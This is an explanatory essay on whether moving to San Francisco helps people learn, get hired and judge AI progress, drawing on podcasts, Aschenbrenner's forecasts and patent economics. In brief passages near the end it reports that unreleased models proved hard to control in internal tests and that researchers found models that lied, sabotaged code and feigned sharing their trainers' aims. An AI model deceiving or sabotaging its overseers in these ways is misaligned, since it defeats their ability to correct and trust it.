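# The advice to move to San Francisco to be near frontier AI development

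## What the advice says and who gives it

People who want to work on artificial intelligence, or to understand where it is heading, often hear that they should move to San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the "frontier labs" that train the most capable AI models, have their headquarters in the city. Many of the researchers who study the dangers of AI work across the bay in Berkeley. Supporters of the advice say that a newcomer who lives among these people learns faster, finds work more easily and sees sooner what the technology will do.

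A short version of the advice comes up in Dwarkesh Patel's *AMA* (2025), a question-and-answer episode of his podcast, on which he interviews AI researchers, company heads and historians. Two friends joined him, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic. Patel said the podcast had improved mainly because it had become good enough for him to meet people like them. He gave little credit to repetition or the slow growth of his audience. The people he met became friends and taught him things, which improved the next episodes, and better episodes led to meetings with people in other fields. He called this his "flywheel". Douglas concluded, "So move to San Francisco?", and Patel agreed, "Yes. If you're trying to do AI, yeah."

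People who repeat the advice tend to leave out the condition in that answer. Just before giving the answer, Patel had described the same cycle working for a different subject, when a single blog post about China brought him a network of people who know the country. The cycle depends on producing work that experts notice and then having contact with those experts. The advice names San Francisco because so many AI experts live there, and someone who wanted to write about China would not be told to move there. Some of the contact does not depend on being in the city. Patel said that much of what goes into the podcast comes from ideas that Douglas, Bricken and a few others give him, partly in person and partly in a group chat.

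Douglas had offered a more general rule earlier in the episode, when a listener asked what a 17-year-old starting college should study. Patel said he distrusted career advice in general and had found most of what he read as a student useless. Douglas made one exception, which was to "put yourself close to the frontier", because the problems that need solving are obvious from there and hard to see from elsewhere. His examples were computer science and biology, studied deeply enough to see where the difficulties are. That is a frontier of knowledge, and a student could reach it in a good laboratory in many cities. Applying the rule to a particular place requires assuming that leading researchers share what they know in conversation well before they publish it, if they ever do. Such know-how, which people pass on by working and talking together and seldom write down, is called tacit knowledge.

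Later the three discussed how Patel might spend money on promising writers. He doubted that grants would find hidden talent, since good writers do not stay hidden for long. A famous blogger had told him that he found perhaps one unknown writer a year, and that everyone else found the same writer about a week later. Douglas suggested another use for the money: "I'll give you money to move to San Francisco for two months". The recipient would meet people, pick up context and taste, and get feedback. Patel liked the idea. He said he had gained a great deal from his own move, and that without it he probably wouldn't be doing the podcast, "at least on AI", to the degree he does. This is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and it concerns the show's subject and depth more than its existence, since he was already podcasting in college.

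Bricken named two programmes that already pay people to spend time on AI research: MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and Anthropic's own fellows programme, which then had about 20 fellows. He said that Anthropic and other laboratories had hired several people through them. He attributed this success to time, funding, mentors and the social standing that a programme gives, and did not mention San Francisco.

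All of this comes from people for whom the arrangement worked. Patel moved and did well, and his guests work for a company that recruits there. The episode did not include anyone who moved, used up their savings and left, or anyone who stayed away and did well.

### Earlier versions

The advice is older than the present AI boom. Crawford (2019), in *Career advice from Marc Andreessen*, cites a rule from a career guide by Andreessen, a venture capitalist, that "living anywhere other than the center of your industry is a mistake". Crawford takes the center of the technology industry to be the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes San Francisco, Berkeley and Silicon Valley. Crawford's reasons for living there are opportunities and connections. Neither man was talking about AI, and the argument does not involve early knowledge of where a technology is going.

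Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, makes a gentler suggestion on a page of his personal website that advises people aged 10 to 20. He tells them to "Figure out a way to travel to San Francisco" and meet others who have moved there to pursue their dreams. He calls the city "Global Weird HQ" and a Schelling point for open-minded, energetic and optimistic people. A Schelling point, in game theory, is a place where people converge without arranging it because each expects the others to go there. Collison suggests travelling to the city, not moving there, and he recommends trips to other places as well. The same page tells teenagers to make friends online with people who excel at what interests them, and warns against holding a view of the world too close to that of the people around them. In Patel's 2024 episode *Patrick Collison*, Collison wondered whether people in their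 twenties should go at all.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, opened his long essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 with the sentence "You can see the future first in San Francisco" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The series forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could plausibly arrive by 2027. As evidence for his opening claim, he says that within a year people in the city had gone from discussing $10 billion computing clusters to discussing $100 billion clusters and then trillion-dollar ones. He writes that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs", and counts himself among them. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the essays to rouse American leaders, much as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the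 Soviet Union.

Aschenbrenner argues that this small group deserves trust because its members followed the trend lines when others thought them crazy, and so predicted the advances of the preceding few years. He concedes that they may be wrong about the next few. Dubach judges in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates have since fared better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner's note on sources lists public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", and only the gossip requires being in the city.

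These advocates also know one another. Aschenbrenner thanks both Douglas and Patel for "formative discussions", and Patel says a foundation that Aschenbrenner once ran supported the podcast when it had a few hundred listeners. Their agreement that San Francisco is the place to be is partly a social circle's view of itself, and three opinions shaped by shared friends and conversations are weaker evidence than three formed independently.

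### A writer who was asked to move

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of an essayist who argued early that AI would advance mainly through scaling, meaning larger models trained with more data and computing power. He spoke with Patel in August 2024, on a trip to the Bay Area, and later published the conversation with commentary as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, which is the fullest record of it. Near the end, Patel asked what it would take to get him to move. Branwen answered that it was mostly a matter of money. He hated to think how many months of writing he would give up for each month in San Francisco, but he would go "in a heartbeat" for a stipend of $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

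Patel then persuaded Branwen to set up a donation page and appealed to listeners on his behalf. Branwen reports that over the next few years he received a six-figure sum in donations and many offers of short-term housing. He says that he "sped up moving to the Bay Area" and began spending much more time there in May 2025. It is unclear from this whether he has settled there permanently.

Branwen's history is evidence against Aschenbrenner's opening sentence. Patel introduced him as one of the only people outside OpenAI who, in 2020, had a detailed theory of how AI was progressing. Branwen worked it out while living, as he puts it, "in the middle of nowhere", by reading papers available to anyone with an internet connection. For years he noticed that the datasets, the models and the number of chips kept growing from paper to paper, and that the results kept improving along with them. The paper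 on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, convinced him.

Yet he does not recommend isolation. He told Patel that a writer working alone can be "arbitrarily wrong" with no colleagues to notice, and that many independent writers come to resent being ignored. He also described a drawback of socializing. His essays depend on long stretches of reading, which a busy social life would leave less time for, and after eight hours of talking to people he collapses in his hotel room.

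*Dwarkesh Patel dinner party* (Liu, 2025) gives an example of the social life, describing an evening in San Francisco that May with Branwen among the guests. One guest had spent the morning having Anthropic's model Claude teach him about multi-latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. When he repeated what he had learned, several people immediately told him it was wrong. Claude had led him to think that the technique changes how the amount of computation grows with the length of a text, when its main benefit is saving memory. The others corrected in about a minute a mistake he might otherwise have held for months, though they admitted that they did not understand another part of the technique either. Someone also asked a guest who had not left the Bay Area in four years, for fear of visa trouble, whether he could at least visit the rest of America, and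 he replied that nothing interesting happens out there. Liu presents all this as random recollections, and much of it is banter, but the evening showed both the benefit that supporters describe and the narrowness that critics complain of.

### Where the laboratories and safety groups are

"San Francisco" in this advice usually stands for three places. The first is the city itself, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) places Anthropic's headquarters in SoMa, the district south of Market Street, where an activist began a hunger strike outside the door in September 2025. In 2023 Anthropic had a team of 160 in one small building, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). By late September 2026 it employed about 5,300 people and had taken nearly a million square feet of offices downtown, including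 a building at 300 Howard Street that it will occupy in stages during 2027. OpenAI is expanding too. *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that its hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive has leased 115,000 square feet near the Transamerica Pyramid.

Google, Meta and Apple are based in Silicon Valley, the string of towns south of San Francisco. Google's main campus is in Mountain View, though its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. In earlier booms, large technology companies started in the valley and spread north to the city to recruit young staff. Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, describes AI companies doing the reverse, starting in San Francisco and then looking south for space. OpenAI signed for 450,000 square feet in Mountain View in February 2026.

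San Francisco is clearly an AI hub, a city with an unusual share of the field's people and employers. A single district there accounted for a quarter of all the office space that AI companies were seeking in the United States, according to *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026), a July 2026 report from VTS, which tracks demand for offices and sells software to landlords. The figure is an imperfect guide to where AI companies' staff work now, because it counts the space that companies want.

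Berkeley, on the east side of the bay, is the centre for AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Many of its organisations share the offices of Constellation, a research centre that fills five floors of a downtown building. Constellation's *Operations Coordinator*, a job advertisement, says that over 100 people from dozens of organisations use the space each week, and that hundreds more researchers make shorter visits each year. A later version of the text, in The Impact Job's *All Employers*, puts the weekly figure at over 200. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, eregis (2025) reports a lower count of organisations from a guide, fifteen to twenty, with Redwood Research among the larger ones. Eregis had not realised that so many existed anywhere. People also gather at Lighthaven, a former hotel whose grounds cover much of a city block. The New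 York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) describes it as the regular meeting place of the Rationalists, a community preoccupied with the risks of AI.

The safety community began moving to the Bay Area long before the AI laboratories had products to sell. A short history on LessWrong, the Rationalists' online forum, records several of the moves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to work on the dangers of advanced AI, moved there in February 2005, when it was called the Singularity Institute. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, followed from New York in 2013. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours arrived in 2016 and left for Britain in 2019. Each arrival gave like-minded people another reason to come, and by about 2016 the community was arguing over whether they should.

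LessWrong has collected quotations for and against the move. One supporter calls it one of the best things a person can do to reduce existential risk, because it puts newcomers among hundreds of possible collaborators. Another contributor says that in-person discussions are far ahead of what people publish. A third, less positive, describes newcomers who were promised a community but found a few well-connected people whose time everyone wants. The collection also cites a 2017 report by the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. In that report, having moved to the Bay Area because of the center was among the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had increased. This may be a selection effect, since participants willing to change cities for a cause were probably more committed to it from the start.

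### Three claims in one piece of advice

Patel's flywheel claim is that people learn faster by spending time with leading researchers than they would elsewhere. The dinner-party correction is an example. The claim would be wrong if people could learn nearly as well from group chats, published papers and AI tutors.

A better chance of being hired is a separate benefit from learning more, since an introduction at a party can lead to a job for someone who learned nothing there. The *AMA* episode covers hiring only briefly, and the route it discusses is open to people living anywhere. When Patel asked whether newcomers could still get noticed by solving open problems in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, Douglas answered that his company still looks for exactly that.

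Aschenbrenner opens with a different claim, that San Francisco residents understand the course of AI progress earlier than outsiders do. This could be false even if the city is the best place in the world to learn engineering and find a job, because skilled people with good jobs can still adopt their neighbours' mistaken views about the future. Even if the claim is true, living there may be of little use to someone who hears the gossip but cannot tell which parts are sound.

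For each claim, it matters whether a person needs to live in San Francisco or only visit. Collison told teenagers to travel, Douglas proposed two months, and Branwen gave his interview on a trip. Paid stays of this length are now common enough that Larkin (2026) lists them in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. The list includes an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and other programmes that require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. A visit may be enough to get introductions and hear what people at the laboratories are discussing. Patel's cycle requires more than a visit because it depends on friendships, which take repeated meetings over years. People with an offer from a San Francisco laboratory already have a reason to move. The advice is mainly for people without an offer, who would be paying to move in the hope of getting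 one.

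## Whether being nearby speeds learning and hiring

Someone who moves to San Francisco without a job offer is betting that it will be easier there to pick up tacit knowledge, get quick feedback and happen to meet people who will recommend them for jobs. They also hope that they can later change employers without changing cities.

The argument from tacit knowledge is strongest where people work side by side. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Collison described *Apprentice to Genius*, which follows three generations of scientists, each trained by the one before. He said the pupils learned from their teachers what first-rate work looks like and how to choose problems that were important but not too hard to make progress on. He also said people in other fields often tell him that they learned what first-rate work looks like only by working with a particular person or organisation, and that this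 permanently raised their standards. Someone who only meets a laboratory's staff at parties would learn much less of this than someone who works there.

People can get feedback with less contact. At Liu's dinner party, people who were only eating with the guest corrected his mistake, although a good group chat might have done it as fast. Recommendations start with introductions, and Douglas said in the *AMA* episode that Patel deliberately introduces people he thinks will interest each other.

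*Location Discussion Takeaways*, a 2020 LessWrong post, gives a first-hand account of chance meetings and moves between employers in Berkeley. Its author worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was then considering a move to Toronto or rural New Hampshire. The author and a colleague named Habryka had each worked for four organisations in the local Rationalist and effective altruist communities. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good and then do it.) The author says this was possible only because so many such people were in the area. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started LessWrong 2.0, the relaunched forum, if he had not known one of his collaborators socially.

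The post also quotes Adam Scholl, who says the Bay Area offers "lines of retreat" because it has so many well-paid jobs, especially for programmers, that people can leave an employer without leaving their friends. This matters to a newcomer whose first plan fails, if those jobs still exist. To test how hard the community would be to rebuild, the author and some housemates went through all the Rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow the institute to New Hampshire.

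The author recommended staying, despite disliking life in the Bay Area more than most Rationalists there do, which makes the recommendation more credible. But both careers belong to people who got a first job in Berkeley, so they are little evidence of what happens to someone who arrives and never gets one. The author adds in a footnote that local groups elsewhere might be stronger without the "Berkeley brain drain", so some of what a newcomer gains by moving may be a loss to the people left behind.

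### Phones and patents

Economists who study knowledge spillovers, the benefits people get from knowledge produced by others nearby, rely heavily on patents. A patent records who invented something, where they lived and which earlier patents it builds on. Patents are an imperfect measure for AI because laboratories publish much of their research as papers and keep much of the rest secret.

In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022), Atkin, Chen and Popov used smartphone locations to find out when workers from different Silicon Valley workplaces met, then examined how those meetings related to patent citations between the workers' firms. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they tracked 425,000 phones between September 2016 and November 2017 and counted 218 million times when two seemingly unrelated workers crossed paths away from their offices, in places such as coffee shops, bars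 and doctors' waiting rooms.

Firms arrange meetings with people they already want to learn from, so meetings and citations could be correlated even if nobody learned anything by chance. To account for this, Atkin and colleagues looked at meetings between workers from businesses next door to the technology firms, in unconnected industries. If workers from the businesses next door to two technology firms often run into each other, workers from the two technology firms probably do too, because of where they all work. Using this method, they still found substantial returns to meeting face to face, and further tests suggested that these returns came from chance meetings.

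This is good evidence that chance meetings matter, because it measures the meetings themselves and comes from the relevant region. But it measures the benefit to firms. Phone location data can't show what the phone's owner learned or whether a meeting led to a better job. The people in the data also already had jobs, unlike most of the people the advice is meant for.

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, studied what happens to a city's inventors when a leading one arrives. In American patent applications from 1977 to 2009, they found 9,178 moves by top inventors, defined as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. The most popular destination was Silicon Valley, followed by the area around San Francisco and Oakland. Arrivals and local patenting had a correlation of 0.97, but that alone proves little about whether arrivals increase patenting, because talented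 people may simply choose the same places.

To isolate the effect of inventors moving in, the researchers used differences in state income tax. A tax rise in New Jersey can lead inventors to move to California, and there is no obvious reason for it to affect Californian research in any other way. Using the moves predicted by tax differences, they estimate that one more top inventor raises local patenting by 6%. The estimated gain is 4% among local inventors who share neither an employer nor a patent with the newcomer.

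The 4% is the relevant figure for the advice because it suggests that knowledge spreads beyond the firm that hires the star. Someone who had moved to San Francisco would be one of the locals who benefit from the next arrival. But the percentage doesn't apply directly to San Francisco, because it is an average over 716 areas, which typically received one top inventor every two and a half years. The largest number to arrive in one area in a single year was 81. If each of them had added 6%, patenting there would have grown more than a hundredfold, so the gain from each arrival must be much smaller in a place that already attracts so many.

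Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, reported that inventors who move to a city with a large cluster in their own field go on to produce more and better patents. The study used data on 109,846 inventors. The ten largest computer science clusters hold 69% of American inventors in that field.

In July 2026 the same journal, the American Economic Review, published a comment by Michael Wiebe that removes much of the support for this conclusion. Wiebe (2026), whose comment has the same title as Moretti's paper, does not dispute that inventors in larger clusters file more patents, but questions whether cluster size is the cause. Promising inventors might choose large clusters, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and raise patenting. Moretti used two tests to rule out such explanations, and Wiebe found mistakes in both.

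One test followed inventors for five years before and after a move but left out the change in cluster size caused by the move. Wiebe included that change in a test of 3,834 inventors who had changed cities and found no effect on their patenting. The other test predicted changes in a cluster's size from changes in the number of inventors in other cities. A programming error left the data unsorted by city, so the program subtracted one city's figures from another's. With the error corrected, the result was no longer statistically significant.

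Failing to find an effect does not show that moving does nothing. If the patent records misclassify many moves, as Wiebe says they may, those errors could have hidden a real benefit. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, a plain-language account of the work, Wiebe advises readers not to "update too much" on Moretti's paper. Still, this study came closest to testing the advice, since it compared the same people before and after they moved, and its corrected version does not support the advice.

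### What the published figure would mean for one move

Moretti's main estimate is an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning that a cluster 1% larger goes with about 0.07% more patents per inventor. If this relationship is causal, moving from a city with 1% of the country's inventors in a field to one with 10% would raise an inventor's expected output by about 17% (10^0.0676 ≈ 1.17). Someone who would have filed ten patents over a decade would file between eleven and twelve.

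The answer depends a good deal on the kind of inventor. Moretti's main estimate covers only the top 10% of inventors by lifetime patents filed. Wiebe rebuilt the data, recalculated that estimate, and produced another for the remaining inventors.

| Inventors covered | Elasticity | Change in patents when the cluster is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10%, as published by Moretti | 0.0676 | +16.8% |
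| Top 10%, data rebuilt by Wiebe | 0.0588 | +14.5% |
| All inventors, as published by Moretti | 0.0182 | +4.3% |
| Bottom 90%, estimated by Wiebe | −0.0346 | −7.7% |

People at the start of their careers cannot know which row they belong to. But the negative figure may be too pessimistic for a move to San Francisco, since Wiebe traces it mainly to the smallest clusters. For top inventors, another of Wiebe's corrections makes the estimated benefit of large clusters higher than Moretti's estimate. A doubling in cluster size goes with about 10% more patents in the largest quarter of clusters and about 1% more in the smallest quarter.

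The calculation omits some possible benefits of moving. Moretti's regressions control for lasting differences between cities in each field, so the elasticity comes from clusters growing and shrinking over time and excludes any permanent advantage the Bay Area has in computing. The regressions also control for the inventor's employer, which removes the gain from getting a job at a better company, the gain most people who move for AI hope for.

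Patent counts also give a trivial patent the same weight as an important one. Wiebe found that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, perhaps because firms there file weak patents to use in lawsuits. In a separate calculation for top inventors, weighting each patent by its citations lowered the elasticity from 0.12 to 0.08.

### Getting hired

The research on patents does not cover how AI laboratories choose their staff. Much of the informed testimony in the episode where Patel endorsed the move suggests that people can get noticed from anywhere. Patel worried that AI would mostly help people who already had years of tacit knowledge, and that newcomers would find it harder to get in than it had been for Douglas and Bricken, who were discovered only two to four years earlier. Douglas's answer about GitHub means that at least one San Francisco laboratory still judges people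 partly on work they can do from any city.

Writing gets noticed online too. Douglas said he and his colleagues had read almost all the in-depth blogs on AI, and that anything good is almost certain to be shared on Twitter. Patel said everyone who matters will read a piece if it is good enough. His example was *Situational Awareness*, whose author had not spent years building an audience. Patel's own first success was a blog post that Bricken remembered Jeff Bezos sharing. Patel did not think the post contained any great insight; he had published several pieces, and one "caught the right guy's attention".

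These accounts probably make discovery look more reliable than it is. The blogger who told Patel that everyone else finds a new writer within about a week can only have been counting writers who had been found. A writer can also be read without being part of the discussion. Douglas recalled that for a week after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, people at every event in the city were talking about them. Someone in another country could have read the essays just as early but would have missed those conversations.

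Public code may also be becoming weaker proof of ability. Douglas expected programmers to go from working with one AI model to managing teams of them. As that happens, a solved problem on GitHub shows less about the skill of the person who submitted it. Employers may then rely more on recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate, which are easier to get for someone who lives nearby.

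MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program offer a way into the field that combines public selection with personal contact. Bricken said that some of the first participants did good work and got good jobs. Later participants were steadily better, and the mentors improved too.

Bricken told this as a success story, and it may be one, but the number of participants hired cannot show that by itself, because it could reflect a selection effect. If stronger people apply each year, more of them will be hired each year, even if the programme teaches them nothing. The laboratories might have hired many of them anyway. A fair test would compare where people who were only just accepted and people who only just missed a place were working two years later.

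The same doubt applies to moving. People who move to San Francisco for AI are likely to have more ambition, savings and contacts than those who stay at home. They would probably be hired more often wherever they lived, so the success of people like Patel is weak evidence of what moving would do for someone else. A programme does have clear practical advantages over moving alone, because applicants find out whether they have a place before they give anything up, and those who get one receive funding and a mentor.

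### Collison's doubts

Collison thought that a significant number of people should still go to San Francisco, but he was concerned about those whose best work would require studying one subject in great depth for many years. His view was more tentative than the title Patel gave their interview, *Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*.

Collison argued that people in San Francisco admire those who strike out on their own and dismiss received wisdom. He called this the city's great virtue and said that his own company fits the pattern. But he thought that people there regard entrepreneurs too highly and do little to encourage deep technical knowledge. His main example was Herb Boyer, who co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech and helped produce cheap insulin using recombinant DNA. Collison said that Boyer could not have done this at 23 because he first had to build up the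 knowledge and skill over a long career.

Collison's other example was a new way of inserting DNA into a genome, announced the day before by Arc, a biomedical research organisation he had helped to start. This work had also depended on long study. He knew of very few people who had succeeded in biology by teaching themselves. Almost all who succeeded had at some point worked in a top laboratory and seen how good researchers do things. He was less sure about hardware, where he had no experience, and suggested that the best training might be to drop out and join SpaceX. He advised people in their twenties to pick some fields that interest them, find out where the standards are highest, and go there to experience those standards first-hand.

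Collison explained that by "San Francisco" he meant a cultural outlook. His main example, Genentech, supports that reading because its headquarters are in South San Francisco. A person can acquire deep expertise in the Bay Area if they are willing to ignore what their neighbours admire.

The objection is weaker for AI research than for biology. A biologist has to learn practical skills at the bench and many facts that can't be derived from a few principles. Much of AI can be learned from papers and public code, as Branwen's history shows, and Douglas and Bricken went from being discovered to advising others within a few years. The San Francisco laboratories also have some of the highest standards in AI, so under Collison's rule a researcher with an offer from one should move there. The rule gives much less support to moving without an offer, because living near a laboratory is not the same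 as working in it.

Part of the objection does apply to AI. Douglas, who favoured moving, also expected deep technical knowledge to matter in four years, when people would be directing teams of AI systems. A 22-year-old who moves to San Francisco and is soon busy starting a company may never acquire that knowledge.

Later in the interview, while discussing how science is organised, Collison mentioned a laboratory in St. Louis run by Gerty and Carl Cori. It was well known but not the most prestigious in the world, and it could not choose the best students each year. As he recalled, six of its students later won Nobel Prizes. By this reasoning, a student who can join an excellent AI research group in another city would learn more there than by moving to San Francisco without a job.

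## Whether living there sharpens or distorts judgement about AI

A good research group in another city can teach a student how to do research, but its members may have little idea what OpenAI or Anthropic will build next year. Supporters of the move think people in San Francisco have a better idea. In the *AMA* episode, Patel said he had changed his mind within the past week on some fundamental questions, including whether AI might improve itself at an ever faster rate, after talking to people from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI.

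Branwen gives a stronger reason for talking to researchers, although he reached his own views by reading. He told Patel that scientists do not write truthfully about where their ideas come from, and publish a tidy story of insight when the source was usually trial and error with a lot of computing power. Readers who believe the story expect progress to depend on clever new algorithms, a mistake Branwen made for years. A researcher's friends are more likely to hear about the failed attempts. Branwen added that researchers can be misled too, because those who know that luck produced their own result may assume that other laboratories relied on deep thought. Correcting that mistake takes conversations with people from several laboratories, which are easier to have in San Francisco than almost anywhere else.

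Bay Area residents can see some of the evidence about AI firsthand. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology who moved from Yale to Stanford in 2025, says in his *2025 letter* that people on the east coast insist driverless cars can't work, even though the cars already fill Bay Area streets. But people can also see this evidence by riding in one on a short visit, without moving there.

### Who has the private information

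Outsiders know least about the models they cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that recent advances had shocked researchers and that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

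This gap makes inside knowledge more valuable, but only employees have it. An employee with access can give the model a hard problem and check the answer, while a neighbour who only hears that the employee is shocked must guess whether the model is remarkable or the employee is easily impressed.

Employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner says that he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, and that this cost him close to a million dollars in shares. A former employee who does sign will be less informative in conversation. Working at a laboratory also changed Aschenbrenner's mind about government involvement in AGI. He wrote that he used to oppose it, as he did in other technology, "until I joined an AI lab".

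Some of what employees know becomes public. People in any country could read Mills and learn from the same article that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A well-connected resident might have heard a rumour some weeks earlier, which could be worth a great deal to an investor but would rarely change what a student should learn.

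People with inside knowledge also disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can solve the problem of controlling the new models, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

### The San Francisco consensus

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, called the local view the "San Francisco consensus." At a technology policy conference in Washington in April 2025, he described it as the belief that AGI would arrive within three to five years and then extend its own abilities without human help, according to RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026). In a December 2025 essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) on a blog about innovation, he listed three beliefs that most leaders of AI development share. They think larger models will keep bringing rapid progress and AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits. Many of them also expect superintelligence,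 AI that far exceeds human ability, within two to five years.

In the essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt warns that a widespread belief can still be false, and recalls that many people in Silicon Valley were too optimistic in the 2000s about the internet's effects on society. He adds that many Europeans are more sceptical about the pace of progress, and that China has concentrated more on practical uses of AI than on AGI.

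Eric Schmidt has given several timelines for AI, but they refer to different events, so they aren't revisions of a single forecast. In Paris in July 2025, he said that many builders expected the world to change within about three years, while he expected it to take about six, according to *Eric Schmidt*, the page for the talk published by its organiser, RAISE Summit. At Harvard that December, he gave a timeline of four years for AI that can learn on its own, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). By March 2026, he was describing a belief that superintelligence would arrive in two to three years. "Everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway," he said, in a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). His qualification acknowledges that he was judging the consensus by the people he knew.

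In the same talk, Schmidt suggested that one reason for the belief is that the people building AI are watching it overtake their own skill as programmers. He said programming suits AI so well because programming languages are much smaller than human ones, examples are plentiful, and the goal can be stated clearly enough for a computer to test the result. The city's many programmers therefore see AI working on what may be its best subject. Residents who expect equally fast progress in nursing or construction may be generalising from an unusual case.

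Wang calls San Francisco and Beijing the two most insular cities he has lived in. He finds technology "more herdlike" than finance, where fund managers expect to be wrong often, keep looking for new sources of information, and always have someone betting against them. At one San Francisco party, a guest told him that nobody needed to worry about the future of manufacturing because "AI will solve it for us." At another, he heard the same about climate change.

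Wang's most telling example concerns Taiwan. He says San Francisco is the only place where people insist that Beijing wants the island for its production of AI chips. He replies, in vain, that Beijing had wanted it for about seventy years before people were talking about AI. This is a clear case of distorted judgement, because anyone could correct the mistake by reading a history book. Wang also suggests that this narrow outlook lasts because people who don't fit in probably leave after a few years. He still thinks there is no better place in the world for a smart young person to go.

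Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, is much harsher. *Cargo Culture*, an essay in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, calls Silicon Valley "a monoculture that sells itself as outliers" and accuses Bay Area rationalists of demanding conformity while claiming to be immune to groupthink. This is more an accusation than evidence, and it overlooks how much people there disagree. Qureshi (2026), introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, describes "multifarious factions" among the people closest to AI. Schmidt also notes disputes over regulation, whether companies should release their models openly, and whether AI could wipe out humanity, but he thinks most of them believe very powerful AI is coming soon. A newcomer will hear fierce arguments about what to do, but may hear far fewer about whether that belief is true.

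The week Douglas remembered, when the whole city was discussing *Situational Awareness*, fits both the view that living there sharpens judgement about AI and the view that it distorts it. A resident could have heard within days what people who build the models thought was wrong with it. But many people were also forming their views by discussing the same 165 pages with one another. Bricken told Patel that he learns a lot from hearing what his friends think, and added, "It's all regurgitation in one way or another."

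### What twenty agreeing friends are worth

When twenty of a resident's friends all expect AGI by 2028, their agreement feels like strong evidence, but its strength depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Averaging many estimates helps because individual errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

Suppose that *n* people make estimates with errors of the same typical size, and that the average correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same error. The number of independent opinions that would be equally informative is:

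n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Let *v* be the variance of each person's error, a standard measure of its size. The average of the *n* correlated estimates then has error variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of *k* independent estimates has error variance v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the formula.

Twenty friends whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent people (20/10.5). Asking eighty more friends from the same circle would raise the figure only to 1.98, and no number of them could raise it above 2. One equally well-informed person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.9, if the resident gave that person's view about a third of the total weight. After the first few conversations in San Francisco, a resident could therefore gain more from a call to someone outside the circle than from another year of socializing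 within it.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the true correlation among AI researchers in the Bay Area may be higher or lower. The formula also leaves out how accurate each person is, and a small, like-minded group can judge better than a varied crowd if its members know enough more. If the twenty friends work at laboratories and their typical error is half that of an outsider, their combined view is about as accurate as that of between seven and eight independent outsiders.

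Shared error may also make people expect AGI too late. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with Rationalists, suspects that social pressure delayed the date in a forecast from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation, which put the arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s. The commenter argues that reasonable changes to the model would have brought the date forward, but admits that the suspicion is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". If the commenter is right, a Bay Area institution made its forecast too cautious in order to look respectable, which is the opposite of the fault Zitron complains of.

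### Forecasts and results

Aschenbrenner's essay is a useful test because he gave dates for his forecasts and drew openly on San Francisco gossip. Dubach compared the forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models would improve greatly by spending longer on a problem before answering | OpenAI released such a model within months, and other companies followed |
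| Within a generation or two, models would master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science | The best score rose from 60% to 94% |
| Electricity, more than chips, would limit American data centres | This became the industry's common view, and waits for large gas turbines reached six years |
| The government would absorb the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 | The laboratories remained separate and competitive, with the deadline still to come |
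| The United States would tighten its controls on chip exports | It loosened them, and President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China |
| Existing methods would probably keep advanced AI under control | Researchers found models that lied, sabotaged code and pretended to share their trainers' aims |

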